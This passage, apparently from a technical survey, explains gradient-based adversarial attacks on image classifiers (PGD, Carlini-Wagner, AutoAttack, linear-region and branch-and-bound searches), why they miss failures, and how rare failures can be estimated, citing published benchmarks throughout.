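Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any point outside the allowed region back inside. For an ℓ∞ ball, Π clips each value to stay within ε of its original and between 0 and 1. For an ℓ2 ball, the search steps along the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and shrinks the total perturbation to length ε if it is longer. The search can start at the original image or at a random point in the ball.

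Take a classifier with two inputs and two classes, and let m be the wrong class's score minus the right class's score:

$$m(x)=2x_1-3\,|x_2-0.55|-1.1.$$

A small ReLU network can compute this function. The classifier is wrong wherever m is positive. The gradient of m is (2, 3) when x₂ is below 0.55 and (2, −3) when it is above. We start at (0.50, 0.50), where m = −0.25, and set ε = 0.1. FGSM jumps to (0.60, 0.60), where m = −0.05, so it fails. PGD with α = 0.06 does the following:

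| Step | Gradient | Point after the step | Point after projection | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 3) | (0.56, 0.56) | (0.56, 0.56) | −0.01 |
| 2 | (2, −3) | (0.62, 0.50) | (0.60, 0.50) | −0.05 |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (0.66, 0.56) | (0.60, 0.56) | +0.07 |

Step 2 would move x₁ to 0.62, but x₁ must stay between 0.40 and 0.60, so the projection sets it to 0.60. Step 3 finds an adversarial example.

The steps are too long to settle near x₂ = 0.55, so a fourth step would return to (0.60, 0.50), where the label is right again. The program should therefore keep the best point it has visited. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) reports that many existing implementations return the last point instead.

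Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on real networks from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the ball of allowed perturbations, but their final losses were similar. The researchers therefore conjectured that no other method using only gradients would find points with much higher loss.

The conjecture held up fairly well for their own networks. They reported 89.3% accuracy on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack. Later, stronger tests of their published networks gave 88.50% and 44.04%.

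### Searching for the nearest adversarial example

PGD searches for the highest loss inside a fixed ball, so the adversarial example it finds is usually not the nearest one. In the worked example, the nearest point on the boundary is (0.55, 0.55), about 0.07 away in ℓ2 distance, while PGD's adversarial example is about 0.12 away.

Carlini and Wagner search for the nearest one directly, for a chosen target class t. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a loss, but with a different loss:

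$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\,f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big),$$

where the zᵢ are the logits. With κ = 0, the loss f falls to zero once t has the highest score, and from then on the search only tries to shrink the perturbation. A larger κ asks for a more confident mistake.

They keep pixel values valid without clipping by writing each value of the perturbed image as (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)/2, which is always between 0 and 1, and searching over w. They can then update w with ordinary gradient steps, using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate.

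The weight c on the misclassification term needs tuning. If c is too small, the search stays at the original image, and if it is too large, the search finds a needlessly long perturbation. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c that works. They tested 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, which took 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target class, compared with one for FGSM.

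They compared seven losses. On MNIST with random targets, the logit margin above always succeeded, with an average perturbation length of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its perturbations averaged 4.35. The same margin computed from softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time.

The softmax is almost flat when a network is confident. One of the poorer losses had an average gradient of about a millionth at the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c can balance distance against loss at both points.

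Carlini and Wagner used the logit margin to attack networks trained by defensive distillation, and fooled them on every image they tried. That defence had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

Carlini and Wagner also describe DeepFool, a cheaper method that treats the network as linear, steps to where the nearest boundary would then be, and repeats until the label changes. For two classes with margin m, each step is

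$$x^{t+1}=x^t-\frac{m(x^t)}{\|\nabla m(x^t)\|_2^2}\,\nabla m(x^t).$$

### Which loss, how many steps and which target?

Cross-entropy and the margin can lead a search in different directions. With pᵢ for the probability of class i, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y).$$

With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss points in the same direction as the gradient of the margin. With more classes, it combines the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their current probabilities, whereas the gradient of the margin points only towards the highest-scoring wrong class.

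Cross-entropy also fails as a search loss when the network is extremely confident. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it can still use a tiny gradient unless that gradient rounds to zero. If the true class's logit exceeds every other by 110, the softmax probability of each other class is below 10⁻⁴⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic stores these probabilities as zero, which makes the gradient zero and leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

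To avoid this, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, DLR is −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5.

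They also developed Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts the step size during the search instead of keeping it fixed. It starts with a step size of 2ε and adds momentum, so that each move keeps part of the previous one. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or if the previous check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each cut, the search continues from the best point so far.

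The table gives average robust accuracy over 43 networks, and a lower value means a stronger attack. The PGD row uses the best of the fixed-step settings that Croce and Hein tried.

| Search | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed step size | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered the average by four to six points, and changing the step rule lowered it by one or two.

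Taking more steps adds little, because the loss soon levels off. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing an attack to 100 steps lowered a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Adding 1,000 random restarts lowered it to 52.9%, but that figure comes from a subset of 1,000 images and could be off by a point or two by chance.

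On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy under attack with 40 steps, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 starts. Restarts can help even though they found that all starts reach similar losses, because a small difference in loss can decide whether an image crosses the decision boundary. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also reports higher attack success with three random starts, on vision transformers and versions of CLIP.

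Targeting each wrong class in turn often works better than restarting an untargeted search. An untargeted search tends to follow whichever wrong class looks most promising at first, even if another class is easier to reach. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) describes images on which untargeted PGD failed with 200 steps and 20 restarts, but on which targeting the classes one by one succeeded.

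In Croce and Hein's comparison, nine targeted runs with the DLR loss beat an untargeted search with five restarts on nearly every CIFAR and ImageNet network, by as much as 12.5 points. Part of the advantage may come from the extra runs.

To check whether a nearby input can be misclassified as a bad class b, the search should maximise Carlini and Wagner's margin, z_b − maxᵢ≠b zᵢ, which is b's logit minus the largest logit of any other class. The targeted version of DLR compares b only with the true class, so a third class may still have the highest logit, as with DeepSafe.

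### AutoAttack

Attacks have so many settings that researchers testing their own defences could easily run a weak one without noticing. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack, which counts as successful on an image if any of the four finds an adversarial example. The last column shows how far each attack alone fell behind the best of the four on the network where it did worst.

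| Component | What it does | Effort per image | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss inside the ball | 1 run of 100 steps | 89 points |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Aims at one wrong class at a time | 9 runs of 100 steps | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the nearest adversarial example | 9 runs of 100 steps | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Searches at random, without gradients | 5,000 queries | 70 points |

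FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) approximates the decision boundary as flat, as DeepFool does, and tries to reach it with the smallest possible change to the input. It can also restart from random points, which *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) places half as far from the original input as the best adversarial example found so far.

Square Attack needs only the network's scores. It changes a randomly placed square patch of the image, keeps the change if the loss improves, and otherwise discards it:

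$$x^{t+1}=\begin{cases}x' & \text{if } L(x')>L(x^t)\\ x^t & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where x′ is the image with the new patch, still inside the ε-ball. Without a gradient, the search is less efficient on most networks. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network it left 53.10% accuracy, compared with 44.28% for targeted APGD. But it was the strongest of the four on MNIST. On one CIFAR-10 defence it left 20.44%, while targeted APGD left 32.34% and FAB found nothing at all.

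AutoAttack became the standard largely because it showed that many earlier evaluations had overstated robustness. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks without adjusting its settings for any of them. On 48 of the networks, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 points on 13 and more than 30 points on 8. On the remaining network, which had originally been evaluated with 180 restarts, it gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher.

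Using a common test also makes results comparable. RobustBench adopted AutoAttack, and by 2022 its leaderboard covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack accepts any wrong label, so it is not designed to check for a particular bad class. Its targeted runs try only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, those nine will usually not include the bad class.

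### The same attack in different software

Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original code. They ran the implementations on nine networks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

For each image, they recorded the smallest perturbation that any implementation had found. An implementation that finds one this small for every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within the range tested scores 0%. The scores measure how close an implementation comes to the best known result, which may be much larger than the true minimum.

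APGD was among the best attacks under the ℓ∞ norm, scoring 97.5% on CIFAR-10. The weakest version of FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100%, so combining several still helps. The top-ranked attacks all reduced their step sizes during the search, and in nearly all of them the step size did not depend on the gradient's length.

Different versions of APGD gave very different results:

| Images and norm | Better version | Worse version | Difference in the code |
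|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 90.9% (original) | 25.6% (ART library) | 1 start or 5 starts |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original) | DLR or cross-entropy |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 97.0% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original) | DLR or cross-entropy |

The first gap is partly due to the benchmark's design. APGD searches within a fixed ε, so Cinà and colleagues ran it at different values of ε to find the smallest that worked. Five starts at each value used up the allowance before the search reached small perturbations. In a check at one fixed ε, extra starts would take longer but would not weaken the attack in this way.

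The other gaps are more worrying, because a user who ran "APGD" on ImageNet could get either result. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. Anyone who reports that a search found no misclassified neighbours should therefore name the software and its settings.

### Why does following the gradient usually work?

A network's loss can have a complicated shape, so a search as simple as PGD might fail. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that it succeeds on the kind of two-layer network that Melamed and colleagues analysed, but with the random weights it has before training. The label is again the sign of the network's score f(x). The network has k hidden neurons with activation function ψ, and the input has d coordinates and length √d.

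The proof uses three facts, each true with high probability: the score f(x) is at most about 1 in size, the gradient's length is about 1, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. The network is therefore almost linear over a region far wider than the distance from x to the decision boundary, so a single gradient step of length about 1 changes the sign of f(x). For d = 3,072, the input has length of about 55, so this step is about 2% of the input's length, up to constant factors.

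The result holds for smooth activation functions ψ if the width k is less than exponential in d. For ReLU, the proof needs k to be at least about d·log²d and d/log d to be at least about log⁴k. With the constants set to 1, no width satisfies both conditions at d = 3,072, so the ReLU theorem does not cover images of that size. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to a broader range of activation functions.

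Training changes the weights, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to networks in use, but there is evidence that trained networks behave similarly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial example, and the target class's logit rose almost linearly along it. They only looked at lines to adversarial examples that their attack had already found, so this does not rule out others that are harder to reach.

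A search also only has to find some point across the boundary, not the point with the highest loss. In the worked example, about 4% of the allowed square is misclassified, and PGD reached that region in three steps without finding the maximum. Ordinary networks allow a search even more margin for error. The one Crawford and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 misclassified points near almost every image, at distances well within the usual limit.

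Adversarial training makes the search harder. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. On such networks, the result depends heavily on the details of the search.

### How robust are the best networks?

Bunzel's 2026 comparison covers RobustBench models published up to 2024, all tested with AutoAttack. The table gives averages, and its last column compares each defended network with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related architecture.

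| Test | Models | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best undefended network | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 87.49% | 99.50% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 91.79% | 99.50% | 3.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 73.12% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 leads on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, with 75.28% robust accuracy. AutoAttack still fools it on about one in five of the images it classifies correctly. On ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255, the ten most robust networks average 77.94% clean accuracy, about 13 points below the best undefended network.

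On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack has risen from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network to 59.53% for the best in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation, a network trained with additional data, and then to 75.28%. Larger networks, more data and better training methods all contributed, so these figures don't show how much of the rise came from each.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that trained networks of different sizes on large sets of synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Robustness increased with network size and the amount of data but levelled off near 90%. Some of the remaining errors were on perturbed images that also fooled people.

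## When does local search miss inputs that exist?

For about three quarters of CIFAR-10 test images, AutoAttack finds no nearby input that the best network on RobustBench misclassifies, but some of those images may still have one. A gradient-based search can miss such an input because the network's gradients give no useful direction, or because the search uses a poor loss or step size. Even with good gradients and settings, it may stop at a local optimum, a point where every small step lowers the loss although the loss is higher elsewhere in the ε-ball.

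### Useless gradients

Suppose a network rounds every pixel value to the nearest sixteenth before classifying the image. Its output then changes only in jumps, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The rounding doesn't remove the adversarial examples, though. A pixel value of 0.40 rounds to 0.375, but if an attacker adds 8/255, it rounds to 0.4375, so the rounding roughly doubles the change. Researchers call it gradient masking when a model's gradients are useless to a search but its adversarial examples remain.

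In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that didn't rely on masking.

The attacks still used gradients but changed how they computed them. For a step such as rounding, the attacker runs the network normally but computes the gradient as if rounding had left its input unchanged. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Some defences run a long inner optimisation loop, which makes gradients vanish or explode. In that case, a change of variables can avoid differentiating through the loop.

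Defences with masked gradients still appear. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined a classifier that combines predictions from several layers and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. The paper found that the classifier's randomness and its method of combining predictions masked the gradients. On CIFAR-10, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, attacks adapted to the defence cut its robust accuracy from 62% to at most 11%.

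Several tests can reveal masking:

- A single gradient step fools the network more often than many small steps do.
- Random sampling or a search without gradients finds failures that PGD misses, as Square Attack did on one of the CIFAR-10 defences in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack study.
- Accuracy stays above chance at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, although an attacker with that limit can turn every image into the same grey square.

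A network can pass all these tests and still have gradients that mislead a search in part of the ball.

### A badly set search

A search can also fail on a network whose gradients are usable. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) ran both PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack on one CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained under the ℓ2 norm. PGD took 40 steps, each a quarter of the ball's radius. The table gives robust accuracy on 500 test images.

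| ℓ2 limit | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 38.2% | 36.2% | 32.4% |
| 1.0 | 35.8% | 32.2% | 21.2% |
| 1.25 | 33.6% | 30.2% | 11.4% |

At the largest limit, 9,999 extra starts lowered PGD's result by 3.4 points, and switching to Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered it by a further 18.8. Both searches could use up to 400,000 gradient steps per image, so the amount of computation doesn't explain the difference. Useless gradients don't explain it either, since the attack also follows gradients. The methods differ in both their loss and their step rule, so we can't tell from this experiment whether PGD's loss or its step rule was responsible.

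When accuracy under PGD levels off well above zero as ε grows, the search is probably failing. With one start, for example, accuracy fell by only 2.2 points when the radius grew from 1.0 to 1.25, even though the larger ball contains the smaller one and much more. The remedy is to try another loss, shrink the steps during the search and target each wrong class in turn before adding more restarts.

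### Local optima

A small example shows what can go wrong when the gradient is correct and the steps are short. Let an attacker change four pixel values, each by an amount δ between −0.1 and 0.1. Each pixel contributes

$$h(\delta)=\max\big(-0.01-|\delta+0.03|,\ \ 0.02-10\,|\delta-0.1|\big)$$

to the wrong class's margin, which is the sum of the four contributions minus 0.06. A small ReLU network can compute this. The function h has a broad hill with its top at δ = −0.03 and a narrow, higher hill with its top at δ = 0.1. Only starting values above about 0.0855 lead up the narrow hill, and these make up 7.3% of the range.

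The margin is positive only if all four pixels are at or very near the top of the narrow hill. A random start leads there with probability 0.073⁴, or about one in 36,000. If the failure depended on ten such pixels, with the threshold raised to match, the chance would be about one in 240 billion.

In the four-pixel example, about 74% of starts end at a margin of −0.10 and another 23% at −0.07. Someone who ran a few hundred starts would see nearly all of them reach similar values and might conclude that nothing much higher exists. Mądry and colleagues drew a conclusion of this kind after their 100,000 random starts on real networks reached similar losses.

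Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, tested that conclusion by choosing the starting points differently. Their "interval attack" takes a small box around the current point and computes two parallel linear functions guaranteed to enclose the network's output throughout the box. If a one-input network has bounds 2x and 2x + 3, their common slope is 2. The attack moves in the direction of this slope, which reflects the whole box rather than a single point. After a limited number of these moves, it switches to ordinary PGD.

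The bounds are too loose to be informative in a large box, and the slope is hardly better than the ordinary gradient in a tiny one. The attack therefore enlarges the box only until the bounds no longer rule out a misclassification or the box reaches half the perturbation limit.

Wang and colleagues picked two images on which PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded, then ran each method from 100,000 random starts. PGD found no adversarial example for either image, and its losses were concentrated between 0 and 1, much as Mądry and colleagues had seen. The interval attack found more than 50,000 adversarial examples. So similar final losses can simply mean that random starts lead to the same kind of local optimum. But the two images were chosen because PGD failed on them, so we can't tell from this experiment how often this happens.

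The broader comparison covers three MNIST networks trained against PGD, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, with 1,024 test images:

| Network | Hidden units | PGD success | Interval attack success | Gain reported | Gain over PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 1,024 | 39.2% | 56.2% | 43% | 43% |
| Five hidden layers | 10,240 | 34.4% | 44.4% | 38% | 29% |
| Convolutional | 38,656 | 7.2% | 11.6% | 61% | 61% |

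The paper's headline figure, an average relative gain of 47% over PGD, comes from the "gain reported" column. The 38% in that column seems to be a mistake, because it matches the gain over Carlini and Wagner's attack, which succeeded on 32.2% of images. If every gain is measured against PGD, the average is about 45%.

On the first two networks, both methods ran for the same time, enough for about 7,200 and 42,000 PGD iterations respectively. The paper doesn't report equal time for the third, Mądry and colleagues' published network, which has the largest relative gain. Mądry and colleagues had found more failures on that network with 20 starts than with one, and AutoAttack later did about as well as the interval attack. Much of the 61% therefore reflects a weak PGD run. The first two networks are better evidence of failures that are hard to find with ordinary gradient searches.

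Training on the failures that the interval attack finds is slow. On a small MNIST network, Wang and colleagues needed about 15.5 hours to reach 80% estimated robust accuracy, 47 times as long as with PGD.

### Comparing PGD with exact solvers

To know how many adversarial examples a search misses, you have to compare it with a complete verifier, which determines whether an adversarial example exists. Tjeng and colleagues did this for networks with 400 to 107,496 ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed. An image is vulnerable if the network classifies it correctly but misclassifies some input within ε of it.

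| Images | ReLUs | ε | Error, unperturbed | Error under PGD | Error found by solver | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 400 | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| MNIST | 4,804 | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST | 4,804 | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST | 4,804 | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST | 4,804 | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
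| CIFAR-10 | 107,496 | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

The solver found an adversarial example wherever PGD did, and on these networks it also found some that PGD had missed. For the CIFAR-10 network it ran out of time on 0.31% of the images, so that row gives a range. The overall error rates can make PGD look more reliable than it is. On the CIFAR-10 network, PGD missed about a fifth of the correctly classified images that had adversarial examples, but its error rate was off by only about one percentage point because the network misclassified nearly three quarters of the images before any attack.

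To see which adversarial examples PGD misses, Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact minimum adversarial distortion for MNIST test images and ran PGD once from a random start. They used four networks with 4,804 ReLUs, trained for perturbation limits (ε) of 0.1 to 0.4. PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was much closer than ε, but its success rate dropped sharply as that distance approached ε.

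Part of the reason is that less of the ball is misclassified when the nearest failure lies close to the ball's edge. PGD can still find a small misclassified region, however. With a linear classifier, that region may be a single corner of the ball, and the gradient will lead there from any starting point. PGD's success depends on the share of starting points from which the gradient leads to a failure, and on a deep network that share is often low when the region of failures is small.

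Distance also doesn't fully explain when PGD fails, because when two networks had adversarial examples at the same distance, well inside both limits, PGD succeeded less often on the one trained for the larger limit. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could make a network look robust under PGD without being robust, by training it so that as many of its adversarial examples as possible lie just inside ε, where PGD succeeds less often.

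*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an adversarial input that local search missed. A convolutional network classified a handwritten 8 correctly. PGD, with 200 steps and ten restarts, found no perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 that changed the label, but an exact solver found one within the same limit that made the network output "two".

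Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss on a two-dimensional slice containing the original image, PGD's best point and the solver's. The misclassified region on the slice fills only a corner of the allowed area. PGD takes fixed steps and projects back into the ball after each one, so it can bounce between the edges without landing in that corner. Over much of the slice, the gradient also points towards PGD's solution and away from the solver's. Smaller steps would fix the first problem but not the second, so both the step size and the shape of the loss can contribute to a single miss.

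For their networks as a whole, Gowal and colleagues can give only an upper bound on how much PGD missed. On MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.4, the error rate was 10.34% under PGD and 14.88% under the solver. The solver's figure counts every image it could not resolve as a failure, so the true difference may be smaller than 4.5 points.

### Searching one linear region at a time

An attacker can avoid local optima of the loss by using the structure of a ReLU network. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, and as long as no unit switches, every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into regions with flat sides. Within each region, an attacker can find the nearest adversarial example under ℓ2 by solving a convex problem, in which every local optimum is global.

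The two-input classifier used earlier to illustrate PGD has two such regions, one on each side of x₂ = 0.55. Solving the convex problem in the lower region gives the nearest boundary point, which PGD missed.

Solving the problem in every region would give the exact minimum distortion, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) therefore check only some regions. They start with an adversarial example from the fast DeepFool attack, pick random points near the best examples found so far, and solve the problem in the regions containing those points.

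The next table shows how long the perturbations found by several attacks were relative to the exact minimum, for 50 MNIST images on networks with 50 and 65 hidden units.

| Attack | 50 units, average | 50 units, worst | 65 units, average | 65 units, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| DeepFool | 1.12 | 1.61 | 1.14 | 1.60 |
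| Szegedy and colleagues' method | 1.27 | 2.29 | 1.02 | 1.35 |

An average close to 1 can hide serious errors on individual images. If an image's nearest adversarial example is at distance 1 but the attack returns one at distance 1.45, the image will wrongly count as safe at every distance limit between those two values.

Croce, Rauber and Hein extended the search over linear regions to much larger networks. They start from training images of other classes, move each one towards the target image until it is just short of the decision boundary, and then check 400 or 500 regions from each starting point. The largest discrepancies came from Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, when they tested it under ℓ2:

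| ℓ2 limit | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini and Wagner | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% |

At a distance limit of 2.0, running PGD from 10,000 starts on every image would have given a robust accuracy of 53.6%, when the true figure was at most 3.2%. An ordinary network had 0.2%, so the training had provided hardly any protection at this distance.

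Unintended gradient masking is a likely cause. The network seems to have learned to round pixels to black or white, so its output is flat for small changes. An ℓ2 attacker can get past the rounding by changing a few pixels a lot. For example, a perturbation of length 2 can change 16 pixels by 0.5 each. But a random start in the same ball moves each of the 784 pixels by only about 0.07, and the network was trained to withstand changes of 0.3, so nearly all random starts land in the flat region. Croce and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation of this network, in which taking the best of 11 varied attacks on each image cut accuracy to 35% at a limit of 1.5, far lower than PGD alone did.

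The linear-region search has a much smaller advantage elsewhere. On an MNIST network trained under the ℓ2 norm, PGD with 10,000 starts sometimes beat it by up to five points. On 100 test images for CIFAR-10 networks with 2.88 million units, the search and PGD with 1,000 starts were usually within one point of each other and never more than three apart. This agreement is some evidence that neither method missed many failures, but no exact solver checked whether both had missed the same ones. The search is also slower, taking 150 hours for 500 images on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, compared with 18 hours for PGD with 10,000 starts at one perturbation limit.

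Branch-and-bound attacks choose regions more systematically. They take a unit that could be on or off, split the problem into those two cases, and bound the wrong class's margin in each. They discard any case whose bounds rule out a failure and pursue the most promising of the rest. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022) does this on a GPU and uses failed attempts by attacks that need less computation to decide where to search. Its attack found adversarial examples for difficult images on which input-space attacks had failed, though the benchmark networks were small by current standards.

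### How much do restarts help?

If each random start leads to an adversarial example with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent starts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each start succeeds with probability p = 1/10,000, then 100 starts have about a 1% chance of finding a failure, 10,000 have about a 63% chance, and about 30,000 are needed for a 95% chance. If n starts all find nothing, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. For the two images that Wang and colleagues examined, this bound means that fewer than about three PGD starts in 100,000 lead to a failure, although failures exist.

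Restarts take a lot of computation when the check covers a whole training set. Searching near each of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 starts per image and 40 steps per start, would take about as much computation as 400,000 epochs of ordinary training.

But the developers can detect a weakness that is common across the training set with far fewer starts. If every one of the 45,000 images had failures that one start in 10,000 could reach, ten starts per image would find failures near about 45 images. The developers would then know that the network has this weakness, even though they had missed it near almost every image. If only one image had such a failure, ten starts per image would have a 0.1% chance of finding it.

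Adversarial training removes the failures that PGD reaches easily, so those that remain tend to have a small p. Ten restarts may be enough for an ordinary network but almost useless for one trained for a long time against the same search.

### What can be estimated when a search finds nothing?

When a search finds no failures, one can still try to estimate how likely a random input is to cause one. Simple sampling needs about 10 billion inputs to see one event with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Multilevel splitting can estimate such small probabilities by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones.

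Let s(x) be the margin by which the bad class beats every other class, so that s(x) > 0 means failure. The method works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random inputs from the ε-ball and find the level of s that the best 100 exceed.
2. Discard the other 900 and copy the best 100 until there are 1,000 again.
3. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
4. Find the level that the best 100 now exceed, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

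Each round divides the estimated probability by ten, so if the level reaches zero after ten rounds, the estimate is about 10⁻¹⁰. Each round uses 1,000 copies, plus the random steps. The linear classifier discussed earlier, whose chance of failing under coin-toss noise was below 10⁻¹⁷⁹, would need about 180 rounds.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to image classifiers. It treats exact verification as the special case of asking whether the failure probability is zero. The program stops if its estimate of that probability falls below a preset minimum. Stopping this way is evidence that failures are rare, but it does not prove that there are none.

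Local optima affect this method too. If the failures lie on a narrow hill, most early samples will be on broader hills that are higher at first, and the method may discard the few samples that could have led to a failure. Small random steps rarely cross between hills, so the estimate can be far too low.

Even an accurate estimate that random noise will almost never cause a failure doesn't rule out one that an attacker could find. For the small misclassified ball beside a CIFAR-10 image described earlier, a correct estimate would be about 10⁻⁹²⁵, which is negligible for someone worried about random noise, but the misclassified inputs would still exist.

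Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a similar problem in small transformers with up to four layers. They tested methods for estimating how often a particular word or word fragment is the model's top prediction when inputs come from a specified distribution. They chose outputs with probabilities between about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured from more than four billion samples. The methods could use only 65,536 samples, usually too few for the output to appear even once.

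Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution that favours the rare output, then corrects for the change. If the altered distribution produces the output 10% of the time, and the inputs that produce it are ten million times more common there than in the original distribution, the output's estimated probability under the original distribution is 0.1 × 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁸. The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity or scores on ordinary inputs and extends it to the extreme values that would produce the rare output.

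Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both were more accurate than simple sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, so it fails in much the same cases as a search. Extrapolation doesn't need such inputs, but it assumes that the model behaves at the extremes as its ordinary activity suggests. If an unusual input triggers a mechanism that is otherwise inactive, the estimate can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

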